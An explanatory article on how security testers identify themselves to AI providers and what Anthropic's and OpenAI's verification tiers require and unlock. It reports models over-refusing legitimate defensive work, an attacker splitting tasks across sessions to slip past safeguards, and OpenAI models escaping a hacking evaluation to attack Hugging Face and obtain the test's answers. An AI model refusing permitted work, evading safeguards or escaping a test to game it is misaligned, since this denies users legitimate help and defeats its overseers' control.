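The header is much less reliable as evidence against somebody. Testers' handles are often public, since many programs credit people who find bugs, so an attacker could put an honest tester's handle on his own traffic. A company that trusted the header would then blame the tester for the attack, the same mistake Clark and Landau warned about with hijacked computers.

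Comparing a request's tag with the account that sent it can expose a crude forgery. Under Anthropic's rule, requests with a tester's handle should come from an account registered to her HackerOne address. If the handle appears on requests from an account with an unrelated Gmail address, somebody is either breaking the rule or pretending to be her. Anthropic doesn't describe how it checks the header, but it has the information to make this comparison. Requests sent without logging in have no account to compare, so Anthropic would have to ask the tester whether she sent them.

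### "I am a safety researcher"

People also try to identify themselves in the prompt, for example by writing "I am a safety researcher and I have permission to test this server" before asking for an exploit. This is weaker evidence than a header because it doesn't even follow a format that a program has agreed on. The model receives the claim as part of the prompt and has nothing to check it against unless the provider supplies other information, such as the access program recorded for the account.

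An explanation of the task may still affect the answer. A request for help with "a login page" could mean many things, and the explanation can make the harmless readings more likely. But if an explanation alone were enough to unlock an exploit, everyone who wanted one would write the same explanation. The provider has to choose a response that is acceptable for everyone who might plausibly send those words, including people who are lying.

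Where the claim appears in the request makes some difference. A company that builds an application on OpenAI's API can write instructions in a system or developer message, which OpenAI's models prioritize over what the user types. Suppose a security company writes there that all its users are employees who have passed a background check. OpenAI hasn't verified this either, but the claim comes from the account holder, so OpenAI knows which customer made it if it turns out to be false. When a stranger makes the same claim in a chat window, there may be nobody to hold responsible.

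With Daybreak, OpenAI reviews the organization before the tester sends anything, and the request only has to refer to the result. A claim made in the prompt doesn't replace that review, and an approved tester gains little by describing her credentials there. She would do better to describe the task, because a clear description can help with the ambiguity that approval leaves unresolved.

### What ties a tag to a tester

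A tag is more trustworthy when the sender must also show that she controls something other people don't, which for most API requests is the API key. A shared key, however, identifies only the customer. Since September 15, 2026, OpenAI has let administrators allow only keys that belong to individual users, or only keys that belong to service accounts. Individual keys make it easier to find out who ran a test, while service accounts suit automated tests that must keep running after the employee who wrote them leaves.

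Keys can leak, however, when people paste them into shared documents or accidentally publish them with their code. A company can limit the damage by making keys expire, which OpenAI has supported since September 10, and by restricting which IP addresses they work from. According to OpenAI's *IP allowlist*, a customer can list up to 50 addresses or ranges of addresses for a project or for the whole organization. OpenAI rejects requests from anywhere else, even with a valid key. It requires such a list by default for GPT-6 Cyber.

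OpenAI checks the address from which a request reaches it, after any VPN or proxy. If a company sends all its traffic through one VPN, OpenAI sees the same address for everyone on it. The list of allowed addresses would stop a thief in another country who had copied the key, but not a curious colleague or an intruder already inside the company's network.

Cryptographic certificates offer stronger protection than API keys alone. When a program opens an encrypted connection to a server, normally only the server proves its identity. With mutual TLS, which OpenAI made generally available for its API on August 29, 2026, the customer's program also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The private key never travels over the network, so it is harder to steal than an API key, which the program sends with every request. If a company requires certificates, someone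 who has copied only the API key can't use it.

A certificate of this kind protects the connection, while a signature can protect an individual request, including its tags. In 2024 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published RFC 9421, a standard for HTTP message signatures. These signatures work roughly as follows.

1. The tester's program chooses the parts of the request that it wants to protect, such as the destination and the header with her handle.
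2. It writes these parts out in a fixed form, together with details such as the time and the name of her key, and signs the result with her private key.
3. It adds two headers to the request. One lists the protected parts, and the other contains the signature.
4. The server rebuilds the same text from the request it received and checks the signature with her public key, which anybody may know.

If an attacker puts a tester's handle on his own request, the signature check fails because he doesn't have the tester's private key. The check also fails if someone changes a signed part of the request along the way, but it doesn't detect changes to parts that the tester's program left unsigned. To protect a prompt, the program has to include in the signature a digest, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the body of the request. An attacker who captures a signed request could also send an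 exact copy, so a careful server rejects requests that are too old or that it has seen before.

Websites have begun to use these signatures to recognize AI agents, which browse and act online for their users. An agent usually identifies itself in a header that any program can copy. Under a proposed scheme called Web Bot Auth, the company that runs the agent publishes its public keys on its own website, and the agent signs its requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025. A website can therefore verify that a visitor is OpenAI's agent, but the signature doesn't show which user sent it or whether that user had permission to test the site.

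A bounty platform could adapt the idea by publishing a key for each tester's handle. Ullrich could then have checked whether plusultra really sent the requests his honeypots received. Anthropic, FIS and Akamai instead ask for a plain header, which works with almost any tool. Signatures would require testers to manage keys and use software that can sign every request. A plain header is usually good enough for sorting logs. Signing makes more sense when a tag gives the sender access to something, or when a company intends to punish somebody based on the tag.

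### One request, from the tester's machine to the log

A tester at a payments company might want GPT-6 Sol to help her check a security fix on a staging server, a private copy of the company's website. Her company has approval for Daybreak Blue, and she works in a project with its own key and IP allowlist.

1. **Her script writes the request.** It contains the model's name, the value daybreak_blue, her safety identifier, and a prompt saying that she is authorized to test the server. So far she has only asserted these things. A colleague could run the same script and send her identifier with his own prompt.

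2. **The request leaves through the company's VPN.** OpenAI sees the VPN's public address. This proves that the request came through the company's network, but not which computer it came from or who was sitting at it.

3. **OpenAI checks the key.** A valid key proves that the sender possesses a secret belonging to this organization and project. If the key is her personal one, she is the obvious person to ask about the request, though someone may have borrowed or stolen it.

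4. **OpenAI compares the address with the allowlist.** If the address isn't on the list, the request fails with error 401. If it is, OpenAI has two independent signs that the request comes from this company.

5. **OpenAI looks up the access program.** The value daybreak_blue matches a setting that an owner of the organization switched on after OpenAI approved the company. That proves the company may use reduced refusals in this project. It doesn't prove that the company owns the staging server, because nothing in the field identifies the target.

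6. **The safeguards and the model process the prompt.** Her statement about being authorized may make the request less ambiguous, but it remains a claim. The model may help her, or OpenAI may still block the request.

7. **OpenAI records the result.** It can now connect the prompt to an organization, a project, a key and a network address, all of which it has checked. If it stores her safety identifier and her statement about permission in the same record, they may look equally solid. An investigator who reads the record a month later has to remember that the identifier is only as reliable as the company's own bookkeeping, and that only the owner of the server can confirm the permission.

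If she then runs an exploit against the staging server, that traffic goes into a different log. Similarly, if she were working on FIS's bounty program, only FIS would see the X-Bug-Bounty header on her traffic, and only OpenAI would see her Daybreak approval. If either company raised an alarm, somebody would have to match the two sets of records by time and content. She can make this much easier by recording OpenAI's request ID with the time and target of each test.

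## Why do some testers choose to be identifiable?

All this bookkeeping takes time, and registering costs a tester some of her privacy. The argument for doing it anyway has four premises:

1. The content of a request often can't show whether the sender is testing or attacking.
2. When a provider mistakes a tester for an attacker, both of them pay for it.
3. Such mistakes become rarer, or easier to correct, when the provider knows who the tester is.
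4. The test is still worth doing when the provider knows.

The last premise fails if she wants to measure how a model treats strangers. The other three are mostly questions of fact, and events in 2026 provided a good deal of evidence about them.

### What a request reveals

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a meaningful share of the threat activity it covers falls in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context.

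The overlap goes further in security work, because testers and attackers often want the same thing, a working attack. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, explains why in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news article about AI models that refuse security work. A suspected flaw may be unreachable or matter only in some rare configuration, and a tester usually has to build the attack to find out.

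*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse people known to be defenders. It used 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting answers too vague to use as refusals. The models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. Refusal rates were highest for system hardening (43.8%) and malware analysis (34.3%), and the models refused no requests to analyze logs.

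The models refused 21.8% of the prompts in which students claimed to have permission, with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of prompts without such a claim. When the researchers reworded the prompts to leave the claim out, the models refused 13.7% of the same tasks. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for prompts that combined a claim of permission with attack vocabulary, but the other published rates imply that there were only about ten of these.

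All three models date from 2024, so the percentages don't describe current ones. The models mistook defenders for attackers, but the study included no actual attackers, so it doesn't show whether a better model could have told the two apart.

A provider can also look at several requests together, and a whole project often reveals its purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes extortionists who used Claude during break-ins and posted one victim's data on a public website to force a payment, which no penetration tester does to a client.

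But evidence from the content of requests tends to arrive after the damage, and careful attackers reveal less of it. In a case that Anthropic traced to Iran, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the user broke the work into smaller sessions. Content is therefore a poor guide to intent at the start of a project, when a block would do the most good.

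### Who gets blocked by mistake

The best-documented case of 2026 comes from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July, the company discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and left a log of more than 17,000 events. The security team tried to analyze the log with leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands and exploits. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company didn't name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own machines.

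The effect of the block is less clear. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, wrote in August that the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face doesn't report how much time it lost, but says its AI-assisted analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Its business is hosting open models, so most other companies would probably have had more trouble finding a substitute during an incident.

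The complaints about Claude Opus 4.7 are more numerous but harder to interpret. Anthropic released the model in April 2026 with new safeguards that automatically blocked risky cybersecurity requests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reports that Claude Code users filed more than 30 complaints that month about refusals of harmless work, including cybersecurity course material. AllMind's *Claude Opus 4.7 has turned into an overzealous query cop, devs complain* gives a figure of between two and seven for earlier months.

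The new safeguards may not explain the whole increase. Rentier Digital's blog post *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* reviews April's refusal reports and blames three sentences that Anthropic inserted whenever Claude Code read a file. The model apparently took them as an order not to edit the code. If that is right, some of these users ran into a badly worded instruction rather than a security filter.

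Claude Fable 5 drew similar complaints in June. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), security veteran Matt Suiche said that merely asking for secure code could trigger the guardrails, which switched the work to the older Opus 4.8. He suspected that any cybersecurity vocabulary triggered them. In July, TechCrunch reported that guardrails were also hindering offensive security researchers, who look for ways to break into systems so that the flaws can be fixed. These are the impressions of experienced people, but nobody in these reports measured how often the guardrails got in the way.

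Some OpenAI customers lost whole accounts. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a development team writes that OpenAI deactivated its account on June 21 after the team had scanned its own app for vulnerabilities. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter, tanwe, blames the deactivation on pasting penetration testers' résumés into ChatGPT. OpenAI rejected the recruiter's appeal, then moved the case to a support ticket. Posters in *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives* report that some accounts were restored and others were not.

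All of these are one side of a dispute. OpenAI has confirmed only that it closed some accounts by mistake in 2026. In a support reply to rvarella, in *Account Deactivated*, it acknowledged a "known issue" that had incorrectly deactivated some accounts. On June 5, it also restored accounts that it had suspended by mistake, in less than three hours, according to a copy of its status updates in Pulsetic's *Incident #4326* (2026). Neither statement mentions cybersecurity, so we don't know how many of the accounts belonged to people doing security work.

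These mistakes range from a refused prompt, which may take a minute to reword, to a closed account, which can mean losing years of files. The provider also has to handle reviews and appeals, and it loses customers. Chris Thompson, head of the security company RemoteThreat, told InternetUA that the restrictions push law-abiding specialists toward Chinese open models. Once a tester moves to a model on her own computer, the provider can no longer see what she is doing.

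A provider might reasonably answer that missing an attack is worse than blocking legitimate work. In June 2026, the US government put export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, at least partly because of a report that people could get around their guardrails, according to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*. No government has punished a company for blocking a recruiter. A provider in this position may prefer a hundred mistaken blocks to one missed attack, so testers may wait a long time for it to relax the safeguards for everyone. They have a better chance of persuading it to treat them separately from other users.

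### How much does it help to know the testers?

The numbers in this example are invented. A provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 200 belong to attackers and 2,000 to testers. Its classifiers flag 90% of the accounts in both groups and 0.1% of the rest.

That produces 2,978 flagged accounts: 180 attackers, 1,800 testers and 998 ordinary users. The classifiers flag nine in ten attackers and only one in a thousand ordinary users, but attackers make up only about 6% of the flagged accounts because testers and ordinary users far outnumber them.

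Now suppose that 80% of the testers register and the provider reviews them separately. That removes 1,440 flagged testers from the main queue and raises the attackers' share of that queue to about 12%. A reviewer who opens a file from the main queue is then nearly twice as likely to find an attacker, even though the classifiers have not improved.

Attackers can register too. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 through HackerOne from two of the companies he or she had broken into. Such payments make an applicant look respectable, though they are not the same as vetted access to a model. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that 40 of the 200 attackers register.

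| | Nobody registers | 80% of testers register | 40 attackers register as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged attackers in the main queue | 180 | 180 | 144 |
| Flagged testers in the main queue | 1,800 | 360 | 360 |
| Flagged ordinary users | 998 | 998 | 998 |
| Attackers' share of the main queue | 6.0% | 11.7% | 9.6% |
| Attackers found in 1,500 reviews of the main queue | 91 | 176 | 144 |
| Flagged attackers in the registered queue | – | 0 of 1,440 | 36 of 1,476 |

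In the second-to-last row, the provider is assumed to have time for 1,500 reviews, pick the accounts at random and recognize every attacker it reviews. It then finds more attackers than it did before anyone registered, even with a fifth of the attackers in the other queue. The advantage disappears when about half of the attackers register.

However, this count leaves out how much damage each attacker does. The 36 attackers in the registered queue are mixed in with 1,440 honest testers, and if the provider checks only one registered account in ten, it will probably miss about 32 of them. Registered accounts may also get fewer refusals, so each of these attackers could do more harm than one with an ordinary account. Registration therefore works only if the provider vets applicants well and keeps monitoring them after approving them.

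Registration also doesn't help the 998 ordinary users. Even if every tester registered and no attacker did, attackers would make up only about 15% of the main queue, so a provider that suspended everyone in it would be wrong about 85% of the time.

### Registered and still blocked

The example assumes that the provider recognizes a registered tester when it flags her, which doesn't always happen. Anthropic warns approved members of its Cyber Verification Program that they may still be refused or blocked on permitted work. According to SC Media, some of the April complaints about Opus 4.7 came from users whose approved exemptions had no effect on the API. Security professionals also complained to InternetUA that verified users could ask the same thing on different days and get a full answer, a shortened one or a refusal.

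Passing an identity check may not prevent deactivation. In *Victim of the False-Positive Deactivation Wave, Without Even a Prior Notice*, an assistant professor of education reports that OpenAI deactivated an account for "Cyber Abuse" although its owner had passed the identity check for Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI rejected the appeal in under two and a half hours. This is again one person's report, but if it is accurate, knowing the user's identity made no visible difference to OpenAI's decisions.

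A security team that expects to need reduced refusals in an emergency has to register beforehand. OpenAI added Hugging Face to Trusted Access only after the break-in. As of October 2026, Anthropic aimed to answer applications for its lowest tier within two days, which is too slow for a company with an intruder in its network.

Cisco Talos argues that a security team can avoid the problem by running its own model, or keeping one ready for when a commercial model refuses, so that no provider can misjudge it. Talos concedes that this is expensive. Buying the processors can take months, and most security teams don't have people who know how to run such a system. A rented service is easier, but it may apply its own filters when it moves customers to shared machines.

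For someone who only needs a tool, this is a serious alternative to registering, and Hugging Face now recommends that defenders have such a model ready. It doesn't help someone who wants to find flaws in Claude or ChatGPT, because she can only test them through the provider's own system.

### When hiding looks like guilt

Registration also changes how the provider sees testers who don't register. In the invented example, the main queue at first contains ten flagged testers for every flagged attacker. After 80% of the testers have registered, it contains two for every attacker. An unregistered tester may be doing the same work as before, but the odds that a flagged account like hers belongs to an attacker are now five times as high.

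Staying unregistered counts against a tester because honest testers are more willing than attackers to give their names. The greater that difference, the more it counts against them. If attackers registered just as readily, the provider would learn nothing from a missing registration. As more testers register, the rest come under more pressure to do the same, whatever their reasons for holding out.

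Active concealment, such as disguising a location or giving a false account of the work, takes effort, so it usually counts more heavily against a tester than a missing registration. Anthropic's September report has five examples from biology. The scientists were using Claude for research, not testing it, but the cases show how a provider's investigators interpret concealment.

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such research can help with vaccines but can also make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute, and found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic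 doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised their location and used a zero data retention service, which hid the content of their requests.

Another scientist spent weeks planning a study of how bird flu adapts to mammals. This scientist also hid their location and had registered with a private email service under an automatically generated name. In a third case, a researcher who was redesigning toxins told Claude to describe them vaguely in progress reports for a national research program.

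Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to these cases, but it writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It withheld their names partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

That uncertainty is justified, because people can have an innocent reason to hide their location. Anthropic blocks these countries, so a scientist there has to get around the block to use Claude for anything. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity connected with institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A disguised location is therefore weak evidence that someone in a blocked country is doing dangerous work.

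Disguising a purpose is stronger evidence, since the regional block gives nobody a reason to do it. But the toxin researcher was vague in reports that other people would read, and may only have been following a confidentiality rule. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it doesn't report how many users who hid something turned out to be harmless, so nobody outside the company can tell how much weight to give concealment.

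Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't both allow useful work and prevent harmful work in advanced biology. It also wants "account and institutional signals" and enough stored data to notice misuse. This position suits a company that runs verification programs, but the cases support it. By design, Anthropic's classifier let the venom and toxin research through largely unimpeded, and a reviewer could not have judged from the content alone whether to worry.

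A VPN, a new email address and a vague project description are each common among security researchers. When a tester uses all three, the pattern resembles the cases in Anthropic's report, and a reviewer who has never heard of her has no evidence that she is different.

### Contact, credit and a record

Besides avoiding blocks, one reason to be identifiable is that people can reach the tester quickly when something goes wrong. The agent that broke into Hugging Face turned out to come from a test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that its own models, running with reduced refusals, had escaped an internal evaluation of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

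The two companies took days to work this out, even though they were talking to each other. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 16, the day Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI made the connection only on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

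If the traffic had carried a name and a contact address, Hugging Face might have needed only one phone call. But OpenAI didn't expect its models to reach the internet, so it had little reason to label their traffic. Models that had just broken out of a test environment also might not have kept the label. Labels help more reliably in the ordinary scans Ullrich had in mind, where the tester knows what she is attacking.

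Testers also benefit from a stable name because a bounty program has to know whom to pay, and a tester who reports every flaw under a new name never builds a track record. Public credit for earlier work can help a security firm get permission for later tests. A firm applying for Anthropic's middle tier of access can cite a recent credit in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and Anthropic asks applicants to make sure that any bug bounty profile they submit is publicly visible.

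A tester who identifies herself in advance also creates evidence of good faith. An attacker who is caught can easily claim to have been testing, but it is much harder to invent a registration from the previous month, a handle on every request and a report sent soon after finding the flaw. These records don't prove that the tester had permission, but they make it less plausible that she was acting in bad faith.

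Some practitioners have considered these reasons and still refuse to identify themselves. A senior product engineer explains why in techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), written in November after Claude Code found a flaw in the engineer's product and the safeguards then stopped the work. Anthropic's verification program would have meant waiting days, sending a passport or other ID that might one day leak, and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. (Anthropic does let organizations keep zero data retention for internal work if they already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models.) The engineer adds that criminals don't have to apply, since they can use open models with the safeguards removed.

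Paolo Stagno is the chief technology officer of Crowdfense, a company that deals in undisclosed vulnerabilities, some worth millions of dollars. He told InternetUA that his colleagues use leading cloud models mainly for reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program functions. They look for vulnerabilities and write exploits on local systems so that the results never leave the company. Registering under a pseudonym wouldn't change that, because their requests would still contain the secret they are protecting.

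## What do verified testers gain, and what do providers ask in return?

Testers willing to register for security work can choose between two main programs, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Daybreak. Approved testers get fewer refusals and, in some tiers, access to models that ordinary customers can't use. In return, they go through an identity check, secure their accounts more tightly, accept monitoring and agree to limits on whom they may work for.

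The table shows Anthropic's tiers as of early December 2026 and OpenAI's as of November 2026.

| Tier | Who may apply | What the provider asks for | What the model will then do | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organizations on paid plans | Proof of identity or business registration, a description of the work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a suspected flaw is real | Offensive work that belongs to the higher tiers |
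| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Also evidence of offensive security work and tighter security controls | Penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | Attacks on critical infrastructure, the most severe techniques |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Also proof of authority to test critical systems, and a review involving the US government | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids | Whatever Anthropic prohibits in every tier |
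| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults and organizations | An identity or business check; a hardware key for individuals | Vulnerability triage, malware analysis, checking patches | Most exploit development, all specialized cyber models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations | Separate approval, stronger verification, single sign-on | Exploit development and penetration testing, with specialized models | GPT-6 Cyber, unless OpenAI approves it separately |

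In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. OpenAI lets Daybreak users test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

All three of Anthropic's tiers include the same models, among them Claude Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and the tier determines which kinds of work the safeguards allow. At OpenAI, the tier also determines which models have reduced refusals. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and both GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards for Blue users. A Blue tester may therefore have to choose between an older model that will do her work and a newer one that may refuse it. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to the Blue tier.

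### What the companies check

For individuals, providers mostly check identity. For organizations, Anthropic asks for a legal name, an address and a business registration number. OpenAI has an outside company, Persona, run a "Know Your Business" check, and then reviews the applicant's suitability itself.

Anthropic asks much more of applicants for Red Team Access. A company with its own red team must document its security program, for example with a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. It must also name the team and its lead, and provide certifications, public research or a redacted test report to show that the team does this kind of work. An established testing firm can qualify with a single credential, such as a recognized accreditation. A smaller firm without one must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified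 testers and produce a recent report, contract or client reference.

These requirements would stop somebody who registered a company last week, but they are less useful for judging a particular test. An in-house team has to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic's list of evidence doesn't include those approvals. If a tester strayed onto a system that nobody had approved, Anthropic couldn't tell from her company's application.

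Anthropic also relies on the applicant's word for much of the security it requires. Organizations "attest" that they run background checks and control the devices their testers use. The Claude Console enforces other requirements, such as the limits on API keys, so a workspace that doesn't meet them stays inactive.

Anthropic may refuse even an honest organization. In October 2026, it listed several grounds for doing so, including doubts about the organization's identity, the risk that somebody could force it to hand over access, and a main business outside defensive work. Anthropic is also more cautious with companies that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, since those companies may pass the capabilities on.

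The approval normally covers only internal work, which creates another problem for professional penetration testers. If a bank hires a testing firm to break into its network, Anthropic expects the firm to apply for itself instead of relying on the bank's approval. Even with Red Team Access, the firm needs a second approval before it can use Claude for clients, usually as what Anthropic calls a managed service. The firm's staff then operate Claude, and the bank receives only the finished work, such as a report the staff have reviewed. Independent bug bounty hunting counts as internal use and doesn't need the second approval.

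Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) gives the reason for this distinction. Someone who can type instructions to a model can try to steer it toward harm, while someone who receives only a finished patch has much less opportunity. For the same reason, Anthropic lets business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security, without giving them direct access to the model. A company that only wants to find and fix its own bugs may not need to join the verification program.

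OpenAI's position on client work is less clear. Its overview of Daybreak allows tests of other people's systems with explicit permission, which sounds like penetration testing. But its onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services", and the overview directs companies with externally facing work to a separate partner program. A consultancy would be wise to get written confirmation from OpenAI that its work is allowed before its first job.

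Anthropic aims to vet Red Team Access applicants within two weeks, but it warned in early December that high demand was slowing reviews. Applicants who qualify for Defense Access can use it while they wait. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

### From one approval to several tiers

Both programs began in 2026 in simpler form. On February 5, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot, along with GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work. New automated monitors would interrupt some legitimate users, and the program gave those users a way to show they could be trusted. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only program. OpenAI also committed $10 million in API credits to defensive work.

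Anthropic's program followed in April, with the release of Opus 4.7. It had a single level of access, based on a distinction between two kinds of blocked work. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, as it stood in July 2026, described them as follows:

- **Prohibited use** covered activities with little or no legitimate defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware or stealing data on a large scale. Approval did not unlock these.
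- **High-risk dual use** covered activities that defenders also need, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Approved users could do these.

Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a September 2 email that its recipient made public, unblocked basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work for one organization. The approval covered only the uses that the applicant had described, and Anthropic could narrow or revoke it if the activity went beyond them. An applicant who described her work too narrowly could therefore find that the approval didn't cover all of it.

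A single level of permission is a poor fit for such a varied profession. A hospital's security team may want to analyze a malicious attachment, while a specialist firm may need to develop a working attack on a power grid. If both get the same permission, it will be too broad for the hospital or too strict for the specialists.

OpenAI launched Daybreak in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026), and added the Blue and Red tiers in August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic introduced its three tiers in October and moved existing members into them without a new application. Among those members, the organizations in Project Glasswing, which had given a small group early access to Mythos, went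 into Specialized Access.

The September email listed command-and-control infrastructure, the systems an attacker uses to direct machines he has already broken into, among the things that would stay blocked, although professional red teams use it too. Anthropic's prohibited list for the new tiers doesn't mention it, and Red Team Access now includes "offensive tool development". Anthropic may have relaxed the rule, but its usage policy still applies in every tier, so a tester should ask before assuming that it has.

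### How much more the models will do

OpenAI has measured the effect of its tiers on requests for advanced tasks, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. For *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it built an internal test of these tasks and recorded how often each model complied.

| Model and access, August 2026 | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
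| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Out of 1,000 such requests, a tester would get about five more answers with Daybreak Blue than with an ordinary account, and 935 more with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

The Blue figure is so low because Blue removes only OpenAI's external blocks. The tester still uses the same model, which refuses most of these requests on its own. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber separately to refuse less. In one of OpenAI's examples, the prompt asked for a Mac tool that would bypass the system's password prompts and decrypt browser cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied it, while the general-purpose model and GPT-5.5-Cyber, the older model for the most trusted users, both refused.

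The test consists of the kind of work that OpenAI reserves for Red, so the results don't show that Blue is nearly useless. Blue is meant for tasks like malware analysis and patch checking, and OpenAI gives no completion rate for those. A hospital's security team therefore can't tell from these figures how much Blue would help it.

OpenAI also designed the test and ran it on its own models, and it doesn't report how many requests the test contains. Still, the gap between 2% and 95% is too large for these limitations to explain. The evidence that Red unlocks advanced offensive work is strong, at least for the models of August 2026. Anthropic's descriptions of its tiers include no comparable measurement.

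A model that refuses fewer requests isn't always more capable. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol in another OpenAI evaluation, which tested how well the models found and reported vulnerabilities in code. OpenAI thinks this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Sol with Blue access did best on a difficult exploit-writing benchmark with a limit of 300 turns. A team with Red approval may get better results by using the general model for ordinary reviews and switching to the specialized one when the general one refuses.

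### Protecting a verified account

An account that can produce working exploits is a better target for thieves than an ordinary one. It also hides a thief better, because everything the thief does with it appears under the name of a tester the provider has already vetted.

There is a busy market for stolen AI access. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes sellers who offer it at 70% to 90% below the normal price, and an organization whose bill reached nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. Kirk works for Okta, which sells sign-in security and so benefits from concern about stolen accounts. He reports on AI accounts in general and gives no example of a thief taking over a verified tester's account. But the methods he describes would work on a tester's account without safeguards, and the conditions of the two programs address most of them.

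A thief can phish a tester by building a fake sign-in page and tricking her into typing her password and the code from her phone. A hardware security key prevents this because it works only on the website where she registered it. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have at least one hardware key. A passkey stored in software doesn't count, presumably because someone who broke into the account that syncs it could steal it.

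In August, OpenAI planned to require hardware keys from September 1, but its help page later gave existing users until October 1. Users who missed the September deadline were to keep ChatGPT but return to standard model access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant sign-in for its two higher tiers and will extend the rule to Defense Access on December 15, 2026.

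OpenAI turns off passwords, emailed and texted codes, and ordinary email recovery for these accounts, because a thief who controlled a tester's email could otherwise use it to reset even a strong login. A tester who loses both her keys and her recovery codes may therefore never get back into her account.

After a tester signs in, her browser keeps a session token so that she doesn't have to sign in again for every page. Malware can copy the token, and a thief who loads the copy into his own browser bypasses both the sign-in page and the hardware key. Kirk's team examined data from 5,871 infected machines, which somebody had posted on the messaging app Telegram in August, and found thousands of valid session tokens for technology and AI services. To address this problem, Anthropic requires testers with Red Team Access to use machines that their organization controls, and Specialized Access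 also requires malware protection on those machines. An independent researcher with Defense Access has to secure her own laptop.

The same data contained dozens of working API keys in plain text. A key without an expiry date works until somebody notices the theft, and in one of Kirk's cases nobody noticed until a software architect opened a bill for $25,000. Anthropic makes Defense Access users replace their keys at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random moment will then work for another three and a half days on average, which is still long enough to do a lot of damage.

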